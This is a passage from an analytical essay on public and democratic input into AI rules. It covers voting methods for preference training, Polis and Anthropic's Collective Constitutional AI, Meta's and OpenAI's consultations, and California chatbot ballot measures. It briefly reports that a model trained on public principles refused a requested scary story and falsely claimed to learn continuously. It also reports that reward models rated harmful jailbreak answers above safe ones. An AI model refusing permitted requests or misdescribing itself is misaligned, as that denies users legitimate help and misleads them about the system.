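The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to mirror the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions, and found similar results. Participants heard no expert testimony, and the system did not check facts. If everyone in a group believed the same false claim about AI, the system could have written a popular statement that repeated it.

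Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method is essentially a majority rule. A statement that beats every other head to head wins, even if the margin is tiny and the minority hates it. The higher weight for minorities was an average over many discussions, so it did not guarantee the minority anything in any one of them.

Other language models may do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 of them summarise 3,000 written opinions on ten questions. It trained an automatic judge on 3,600 human assessments, checked it against another 900, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. It did not test the Habermas Machine, which also predicts how each person would rank the statements. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system,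 warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language. They would still have one vote each in the simulated election, but the system might cast it for the wrong statement.

Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom that Habermas thought deliberation needs. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement.

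Getting people to take part is also difficult. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. If the decision is about AI, this could leave out many of the sceptics.

### Other ways to count

Gölz and colleagues compare training methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the average satisfaction users would get from the best possible model to the average they get from the trained model. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the satisfaction available.

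Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. The lowest worst-case distortion any method can guarantee is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At β = 10 it is about 5. It rises with β because people who always pick the answer they like better, even when they barely prefer it, reveal nothing about how much they care.

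Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lowest figure. It looks for the mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, so it can still give a result when preferences form a cycle. When β is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad. If training also has to keep the model close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are mathematical limits for contrived cases, and a typical chatbot's distortion may be far lower.

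Higher average satisfaction does not necessarily help a minority. In the example with 60 and 40 annotators, A beats both rivals, so Nash learning would choose A every time. The 40 in the minority would get their last choice, whereas the Borda count gave them their first.

Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, a test that gives minorities a guarantee and that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group can block an option if all its members prefer a large enough share of all the options to it, and smaller groups need a larger share. A group with 40% of the votes needs more than 60% of the options. The 40 annotators prefer two of the three answers (67%) to A, so they can block A. All 100 prefer B to C, so together they can block C. The 60 prefer only one of the three answers (33%) to B and would need more than 40% to block it, so B is the only answer left.

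But if the list contains only A and B, the 40 prefer just half the options to A and can no longer block it. Whoever writes the list can therefore strengthen or weaken the veto. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must accept the source of the options. They tested their approach on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so its value in a real dispute is unknown.

Another approach gives priority to whoever is worst off. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried a rule that considered only the most dissenting participant, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. This prevents a comfortable majority from ignoring someone who would suffer badly. But it can let one person with an extreme objection decide for 99 others, and it rewards people for exaggerating their objections. If a developer protects the worst-off group in the same way, the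 other groups still won't know how well the model will serve them.

A developer could instead train an AI to give different answers to different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single system to do this for groups that may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the group that Nash learning served worst, distortion averaged 1.28, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28% more satisfaction. The new method reduced the worst group's figure to 1.08.

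This is an improvement for matters of taste, and a chatbot could use it to set its tone or level of detail. But the developer must list the groups before training and know which ones a user belongs to. A minority missing from the list gets no guarantee of its own, and small groups need more data. The method also cannot settle a dispute about what a model may do to other people. If one group wants help with dangerous biology experiments and another wants the model to refuse, giving each group its preferred answer still exposes the second group to the risk.

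In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), Tyler John proposes that AGI follow a process that responds to all of each person's values, including how strongly they hold each one. Under this "Deep Democracy", 51% of people could not simply impose their wishes, and even someone with very unusual values would have some influence on the future. John adds that this would hedge against moral error, because no single moral theory would control everything.

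Deep Democracy is easier to imagine for choices that people can divide, such as how much to spend on a project that few people love, than for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a dangerous model. John mentions quadratic voting as one attempt at his ideal. Each extra vote on the same issue uses more of a voter's budget than the last, which discourages exaggeration, but someone must decide how large each voter's budget is. Because some people value dominating others, a process that gave weight to everyone's values would still need a constitutional structure, with rights that no strength of preference could override. People would also have democratic input but not democratic control unless they could check and correct the AGI's reading of their values.

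### Who chose the annotators and the rule

An annotator's choice depends partly on the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on these choices and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts. The figure was 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness choices and 25% for one trained on both.

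The problem arose partly because a single score hid the conflict between the two instructions. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and then judged answers by the bottom of the range, the figure fell from 25% to 13%. The model's accuracy in recognising helpful answers dropped only from 68% to 66%. This method can show a developer where people disagree, but the developer still decides what to do about it.

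In ordinary preference training, the developer chooses the annotators, the questions they are asked, the answers they compare, the formula that combines their choices and the strength of the penalty. Each of these can change the result, as the examples with 60 and 40 annotators show. Annotators who disagree with the outcome have no procedure for challenging it. Although the process contains something like a vote, it belongs at L0 on the Democracy Levels because nobody selected the annotators to represent the public and they have no say over how the developer uses their choices.

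In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should have a say at every stage of AI development, starting with whether anyone should build a system for a given purpose. Later stages include collecting the data, choosing how to label it and setting the training objective. They accept that few people can judge a model's architecture, but think the public may have views on its effects, such as its energy use or how easily people can understand the model's decisions. Organisations with technical knowledge could represent the public on such questions.

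This would also require deciding how much weight to give each affected group. Bachmann and colleagues suggest leaving that decision to a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot override the public with technical arguments. Their paper proposes a framework and does not test such a council. A council could set the weights before training and publish its reasons, but it would need access to the training process to check whether the developer had used those weights.

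## Chatbot rules written with public input

Several companies have asked the public to help write the rules for their AI models. Anthropic did so in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, which it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit in San Francisco. Meta and OpenAI have since consulted the public by other methods.

### Recruiting the participants

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults for the experiment, matching the US population in age, gender, income and region. The company could not match them by race because its tracking tools did not allow it.

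The organisers also wanted participants who knew something about AI, because people in their pilot runs had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. They invited only those who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, citing a poll in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product have not recently both discussed it and read about it. The participants resembled the country in age and income, but they were probably more interested in AI than the public as a whole.

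### Statements, votes and moderation

Participants used Polis, an open-source program for large online consultations. It shows users short statements from other participants, one at a time, and users can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements, but in this experiment they had to vote on 30 first. Participants read in the instructions that the results would become rules for an AI chatbot.

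The organisers wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing AI constitution. Some were uncontroversial, such as a rule against threatening users, while others took sides on free speech or historical injustice.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that figure matches the number of votes per submitted statement.) CIP alone moderated the submissions, using criteria fixed beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, along with requests that training on written principles could not fulfil. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted.

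Most of these removals were probably routine, but some limited what participants could vote on. CIP removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity and another that people with a criminal record should not have access to it. Training the chatbot on principles could not have enforced either rule. Participants could therefore vote on how the chatbot answered people but not on who could use it.

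On average, each participant voted on at most one in seven of the remaining statements. Nobody voted on the finished document.

### How Polis measures agreement

Polis looks for statements that people with different outlooks support. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. The program records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills in missing votes with the average vote on each statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into two to five groups. The groups depend on how people voted, not on their party, age or religion. Anthropic's experiment had two groups.

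For each group, Polis estimates the probability P that a member agrees with a statement:

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted, and they matter less as votes come in. Polis then multiplies the probabilities for all the groups to get the statement's group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × …

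Suppose 100 people are divided into a group of 70 and a group of 30. Without the small correction, two statements might score as follows.

| | Agreement in group of 70 | Agreement in group of 30 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Second statement | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Both statements would pass under majority rule, the first by a larger majority. Group-aware consensus ranks the second far higher because most of the smaller group rejects the first. Small and colleagues say this helps protect against a tyranny of the majority.

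The score ignores how large each group is. If the groups had 90 and 10 members and their levels of agreement stayed the same, the first statement would still score 0.18. With groups of 70 and 30, one extra agreement from the smaller group would raise the first statement's score by 0.03, about ten times as much as one from the larger group. For a single statement, this breaks May's anonymity condition, since the result depends on who agreed as well as how many. It also differs from the proportional veto core, which gives larger groups more power to block.

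A minority gets this protection only if its members vote alike on enough statements for Polis to put them in a group of their own. Suppose that disabled people make up 5% of each of two groups, and that all of them object to a rule that everyone else supports. The rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which looks like near-total consensus. Disabled people would need protection from outside the formula, such as a right to equal treatment.

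The number of groups also affects the result. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 if Polis finds two groups and 0.44 if it finds five.

### Turning statements into an AI constitution

The organisers still had to set a minimum score for accepting statements. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing AI constitution and accepted the highest-scoring statements until the public's version contained the same number. They wanted a document similar in length and density to one they knew worked in training. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups.

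The median score of 0.70 was below the cutoff, so more than half of the statements failed. A statement that scored 0.70 had the support of at least 70% of each group, which would satisfy most supermajority rules. It failed because the cutoff was chosen to give the public's document a length based on that of the company's own document.

Some statements, such as "AI should not give advice", had little support overall. Others failed because the groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues give two examples, one that puts the common good ahead of individual rights and one that puts individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. They list both as public statements, but the same wording appears among the organisers' seed statements. The final text also leaves out democracy, free speech and the needs of marginalised communities, although seed statements had raised all three. A high threshold produces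 rules that few people oppose, but it leaves the most disputed questions to the developer.

Three people then merged similar statements, settling disagreements by consensus. Ten statements about objectivity, for example, became four principles. The organisers also rewrote each statement as an instruction to suit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post that preceded the paper, acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better.

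Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the public's AI constitution beside the company's own. The public's version has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58, and about half of the ideas overlap. The public's version emphasises balanced information and people with disabilities more, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. The last 15 principles in Anthropic's version concern an AI's own goals, identity or desire for power, and threats to humanity. The public's version covers these subjects in a few lines, partly because the organisers had merged repeated ideas.

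### Training and testing the model

Anthropic's Constitutional AI training method replaces much of the human feedback in RLHF with a model's judgments. A grading model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Training then makes answers like the one it picked more likely.

Anthropic trained two small models, one on each AI constitution, with the same data and settings. Early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for harmful behaviour, so the engineers had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness data. Anthropic later said that using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

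| Test | Model trained on the public's principles | Model trained on Anthropic's principles | Claude Instant 1.2, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The two models were about equally capable and helpful. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's principles led by 22 Elo points, which means that raters would choose it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant, while the earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

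The clearest gain for the public's principles was on BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories, which included race, religion, age and disability. The largest improvements were for physical appearance and disability, and the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement for disability. Anthropic called the overall difference clear but small. Only one model was trained on each document, so it is hard to say how reliably another public process would produce the same gain.

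On a test based on American opinion polls, both models answered more like liberals than conservatives. The model trained on the public's principles was 2–3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This fits the wish for impartiality among the people who contributed those principles. People may want a say in a chatbot's rules without wanting it to share their politics.

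These tests didn't directly measure whether the models followed their principles. The researchers also compared the models' answers to prompts chosen to bring out differences. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, while the other wrote one. The public's AI constitution includes an instruction to choose the least scary response. Participants who supported this instruction may have been thinking of a chatbot that frightened people, not of horror stories users asked for.

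The model trained on the public's principles also claimed to learn continuously and grow smarter with more data. The other model correctly replied that it did not learn from new experiences. Huang and colleagues connect the false claim to a principle favouring responses that show learning and improvement. This rule, which sounded sensible to voters, had apparently contributed to a misleading answer. The researchers did not measure how often the model gave such answers.

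### What Anthropic did with the result

In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project called the experiment a success and hoped that developers would build similar processes into their main models. Anthropic kept the new model for research and continued to use principles it had chosen itself for its commercial models. However, its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 reported that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic decided which principle to adopt, and the participants had no procedure for challenging its choice.

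In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer AI constitution for Claude, which explains its rules instead of only listing them. Anthropic's staff wrote it with some outside comments and did not put it to a public vote. Votes on single sentences can produce a list of principles more easily than a long argument. But Anthropic could still have asked a representative group to judge drafts or to choose between rules on disputed subjects.

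Anthropic had made larger claims for public input in its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), where it said that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The transparency claim is well supported, because the organisers published the votes, their code and both AI constitutions, so outsiders can recalculate the scores and dispute how statements were merged. The accountability claim is weaker, because Anthropic faced no penalty for setting the result aside. This is why Ovadya and colleagues put the experiment no higher than L1 on the Democracy Levels.

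### Meta's Community Forums

Polis participants voted without speaking to one another. Meta instead used deliberative polling, a method designed to find out what people would think after studying and discussing a subject. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials and talks in small groups. The groups agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, and the participants then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys but doesn't join the discussions, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from that of other events.

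In October 2023, Meta held a weekend forum on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with another 1,108 people in the control groups (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants considered 38 proposals in video discussions, on a platform that managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet participants and intervened when people were rude.

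Democracy Technologies, a publication Meta invited to observe, listened to a group discuss romantic relationships with chatbots. One person had no objection as long as users knew they were talking to an AI. Another found the idea creepy but, on reflection, thought it might be less harmful than some alternatives. Polis would have recorded only whether each person agreed with a statement.

The table shows the percentage of participants who favoured four proposals before and after deliberation, and the share who thought AI had a positive impact.

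| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a person's past conversations without telling them | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the person knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Draw on the views of national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
| Draw on those views unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68 | 51 → 62 |
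| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The pattern on privacy is clearer, because support for using conversations without telling people fell in all four countries. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself with every answer fell from 34% to 19%, while support for periodic reminders rose from 27% to 37%. Participants may have concluded that constant reminders would be irritating and add little.

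The answers about national organisations resemble the argument for constitutional structure. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could reflect the outlook of a user's country, but wanted human rights to limit this. After deliberation, adding this limit raised support by 18 to 40 percentage points, depending on the country.

Chang and colleagues are too confident when they describe the participants as highly representative and say that the results apply to the general population of each country. The polling firm YouGov drew the samples from its panels of volunteers. It interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part, and invited 3,974 of those. In the end 1,545 participated, about 9% of those interviewed. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, for example, but not for unmeasured differences between people who will give up a weekend to discuss chatbots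 and people who won't. The control groups were drawn from the same interested people, so they help to identify the effect of deliberation but don't show that the participants represent the general population.

Meta ran another forum in October 2024, with 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. It covered AI agents, which are systems that can act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), participants considered how agents should personalise their help and interact with users. At an industry-wide forum in 2025, 47% of American participants thought after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 54% in 2023. The two samples contained different people, but the drop is a reason to repeat these forums before relying on an old result.

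Particular rules for Meta's chatbots are hard to trace to these forums. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presented the 2023 forum as feedback to complement advice from experts and others. Meta chose the countries and could decide how much weight to give the answers. The forums gave far fewer people a say than Facebook's votes did, but those people had time to learn about the subject and question experts. Participants had no way to enforce the result in either the forums or the votes.

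### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in how the public could help decide the rules for AI systems. The grants funded the development of methods rather than a vote on ChatGPT's rules, and OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions for the time being. The programme's most direct result inside the company was a new team, Collective Alignment, announced in January 2024.

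OpenAI's Model Spec sets out written rules for how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the rules. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes a larger effort to turn public views into amendments.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. This method could catch problems like the one with scary stories, because participants judged actual answers rather than a general instruction.

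To compare people's rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, which ranked the same answers by how well they complied. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec, so the 80% figure does not mean that four-fifths of them approved of it. The figure also depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the Spec can be read in different ways and that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its rankings. If the model misread a rule in a way that matched most people's preferences, the measured agreement would be too high.

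OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted chatbots to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a request the automated method had missed. But human readers would struggle to keep up with many more participants.

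OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences, but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

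OpenAI had a reasonable concern about political content. A company has to consider the harm to people outside a conversation if campaigns produce millions of persuasive messages, and people who rank one message at a time are likely to miss that harm. However, OpenAI itself judged how strong this reason was, and participants had no chance to reply to it.

The company also said that public proposals to change a rule were less likely to succeed the higher the rule stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules at the top, which users and outside developers cannot override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism, which gives the public democratic input but not control.

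### The case for a public AI constitution

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues for a much stronger form of public authorship in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). He thinks that as AI systems gain authority in areas such as health care, education and law, they need the kind of legitimacy people expect from public institutions. Written principles help because people can read and criticise them. But principles chosen by a company lack public authority, and they don't explain why a model reached a particular decision.

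Abiri proposes that citizens deliberate on an AI constitution, so that it carries the authority of the people who helped write it. "AI courts" would apply its principles to concrete cases, so the public would not have to foresee every case when it approved a principle. A court could rule, for example, that a chatbot should not frighten people unexpectedly but may write a horror story for an adult who asks for one. Developers would then use the resulting case law in training.

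Waldron's objection to giving judges the last word would also apply to these courts. Their rulings would be easier to defend if a legislature or another public vote could revise them. Abiri's proposal also depends on whether developers can train models to follow a ruling consistently, which Anthropic's experiment did not test.

A second difficulty is deciding which public should write the document. Anthropic consulted Americans, but people in many countries use Claude, and their views can differ. After deliberating in Meta's forum, 65% of Brazilians favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise conversations, compared with 32% of Germans. A developer could follow a different rule in each country on a question like this, but not if anyone can download the model's files.

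Even within one country, it would be a stretch to say that 1,000 selected people wrote an AI constitution on the nation's behalf. Most citizens never knew that the participants were representing them, and they could not vote the participants out. A representative group could write a draft for the whole electorate to accept or reject. That would give the document a broader claim to legitimacy, though a single yes-or-no vote would combine separate questions, as the Austrian and Facebook ballots did.

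Doubts about expertise apply more to some rules than to others. People need no technical training to say whether they want to know when they are talking to a machine, but they are less likely to foresee how a principle about learning from mistakes will change a model's answers. Huang and colleagues suggest giving participants examples of model behaviour. Organisers could go further by training a trial version on the draft and showing participants its answers before they vote on the final text.

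Participants would still need the developer's help. Anthropic doubted that its own team could have trained the models without working closely with the people who invented the method. An outside panel would find it even harder to check whether a company had trained a model faithfully. The panel would need access to the training records and the finished model, and probably engineers of its own.

The most serious objection is that companies can ignore the result, and better sampling or discussion can't change that. Abiri argues that public authorship gives people a reason to accept an AI system's authority. They lose that reason if the developer can adopt one principle out of 75 or replace the whole document whenever it chooses. A legislature could make the text binding by requiring developers to train on it and allowing a regulator or court to check that they had.

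However, making every result binding could have put other people at risk, because OpenAI's participants judged answers without considering children's safety or mass political persuasion. OpenAI could have dealt with this risk by keeping a narrower veto. Before the survey began, it could have published the safety grounds on which it might reject a proposal and appointed someone outside the company to hear objections.

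## American ballot measures on AI and data centres, 2025 to 2026

Voters can use a ballot initiative to pass a rule that a court will enforce against an AI developer, which participants in the companies' consultations could not do. In California, a children's advocacy group and OpenAI both tried to put such a rule on the November 2026 ballot, but gave up before the vote. The measures that reached American voters that month were local and concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

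### Rival texts on chatbots and children

The California dispute concerned companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which required companies to have a protocol for users who mention suicide and to remind children every three hours that they were talking to an AI. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conversation.

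A week after the veto, supporters of AB 1064, led by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed an initiative that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The initiative would also have let private individuals as well as the state seek money from companies, and required schools to ban internet-enabled devices during lessons, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025).

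In December OpenAI filed a rival initiative. Its main provisions included notices that the chatbot was not human, a suicide protocol and reports to a state office (Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*). SB 243 already required all of these, but passing them again as an initiative would have made them harder to strengthen. Padilla objected that lawmakers would need two-thirds of both houses to add further protections (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*).

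Each initiative stated that if both passed, only the one with more "yes" votes would become law. This rule can defeat the text that most voters prefer. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer the strict text and vote for it, but 20 of them also vote for the mild text because they would rather have mild rules than none. If another 40 vote only for the mild text, both measures pass, but the mild one wins by 60 votes to 55. A company that fears a strict initiative therefore has a reason to file a milder one, and CalMatters reported that critics accused OpenAI of doing this.

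### The merged measure

On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI replaced their two texts with one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and stop their chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. It left out the ban on smartphones in schools and Common Sense's proposal to keep children from using any chatbot capable of erotic conversation.

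The merger also changed who could enforce the rules. Common Sense's original text gave people a right to sue, but the merged measure relied on the state attorney general and financial penalties, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. A family that believed a company had broken the rules would have had to persuade the attorney general, an elected official, to bring a case.

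In February, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California argued in a letter to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections (Common Cause, 2026). LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports two more objections, that the measure's definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress and that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the other advocates who had been working on the issue. Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

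Critics also worried about how hard the measure would be to amend. CalMatters reported that it would change the state constitution, but the official title in the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation* (2026) calls it an "Initiative Statute", an ordinary law passed by voters. In California, voters must normally approve any change to such a law. Ballotpedia explained that this one let the legislature amend it with a two-thirds vote and the governor's signature, provided the change was consistent with the original. It was therefore easier to amend than most initiatives but harder to amend than a law passed by the legislature. In the 40-member state Senate, 14 members could have blocked an amendment that the other 26 supported.

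The measure's sponsors could begin collecting signatures on 10 February. Two days later, the campaign groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead in a joint statement (Fairplay, 2026). In March, a wider coalition was still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully, according to EPIC (2026). By July, the Assembly committee had reported that both sponsors had halted the effort.

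### What the legislature passed instead

Padilla and his colleagues then wrote SB 1119, which the Assembly committee described as building on the initiative's framework. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the bill and, in a letter to Newsom, cited its own leadership on the abandoned initiative (OpenAI, 2026).

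Most of the new rules take effect in July 2027. By default, a child will be able to use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Chatbots may not claim to be conscious or simulate romantic interest in a child. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also restores part of what the merger had removed. A child who suffers actual harm because a company broke certain rules can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

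Lawmakers also weakened some provisions. In July the bill required yearly audits and allowed punitive damages, and industry groups opposed it unless lawmakers made compliance less burdensome. The final version requires the first audit by 2029 and one every two years after that, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032, and does not mention punitive damages.

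The rule on warning parents also changed. The July text required companies to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk of harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The signed text is looser and lets a company either notify the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line when a threat is credible and imminent.

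Unlike the initiative, SB 1119 went through public hearings where both sides could ask for changes, and a later legislature can amend it by a simple majority. The initiative put pressure on lawmakers, but how much it contributed is unclear because Newsom had already promised to work on a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064.

### Who decides what voters are asked

The people who draft an initiative decide which proposals voters must accept or reject together. Under Common Sense's first text, voters who wanted safer chatbots would also have had to accept a ban on phones in schools. After the merger, voters could no longer have chosen both strict rules and a right to sue. Austrians faced the same difficulty in the Zwentendorf referendum, but a government had written that question, whereas a company helped write this initiative's rules, which it would have had to follow.

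Whether a draft gets any further depends on money. The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures within six months. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) found in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy* that only 19% of the 2,152 initiatives submitted since 1911 had reached the ballot and that voters had passed 35% of those, or about one in 15 of all those submitted. CalMatters reported that Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on a successful initiative that exempted them from treating drivers as employees. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense, said that if the legislature passed rules similar to the sponsors' proposal, it would "save us a lot of money".

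The sponsors can also withdraw an initiative before the election, even after enough voters have signed it. The legislature introduced this rule about a decade ago to encourage compromise. On 25 June 2026 the sponsor of a measure on sexual misconduct by rideshare drivers withdrew it after it had qualified for the ballot, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponent Withdraws Initiative to Expand Liability and Impose Duties on Rideshare Companies* (2026). The people who had signed it had no vote on the withdrawal.

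This power is useful because hearings can improve a text that voters could only accept or reject. But it also lets the sponsor give up the public vote in a private deal. A fairer rule could require sponsors to publish any agreement they made, and could give the people who signed the petition time to nominate someone to take over the measure.

Other Californian proposals dealt with advanced AI more directly. One would have created a state commission with power to slow or stop a model's development if the commissioners suspected a risk of catastrophic harm. It did not reach voters either. In February 2026 Alexander Oldham withdrew his two initiatives on AI companies. *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* and *Memorandum #26045* (both Hackeling, 2026) give official notice of the withdrawals.

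### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Reports differ on how many data-centre measures Americans voted on. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted 41, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45. Both relied on the same tracking website. Engadget's total consisted of 33 restrictions that had passed, six on course to pass, one defeat and five places without results. WOWO, a radio station relaying the Ohio Capital Journal, later gave a total of 47, of which 44 had gone against data centres, one in favour and two were undecided. The later figure probably includes places missing from the first counts.

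The data centre votes in all ten states were local, and many of the measures were not bans, although The New Republic's headline says that the states "voted to ban" data centres. Ohio held the most votes, with the following results:

| Measure | Share of votes on the side of restriction |
|---|---|
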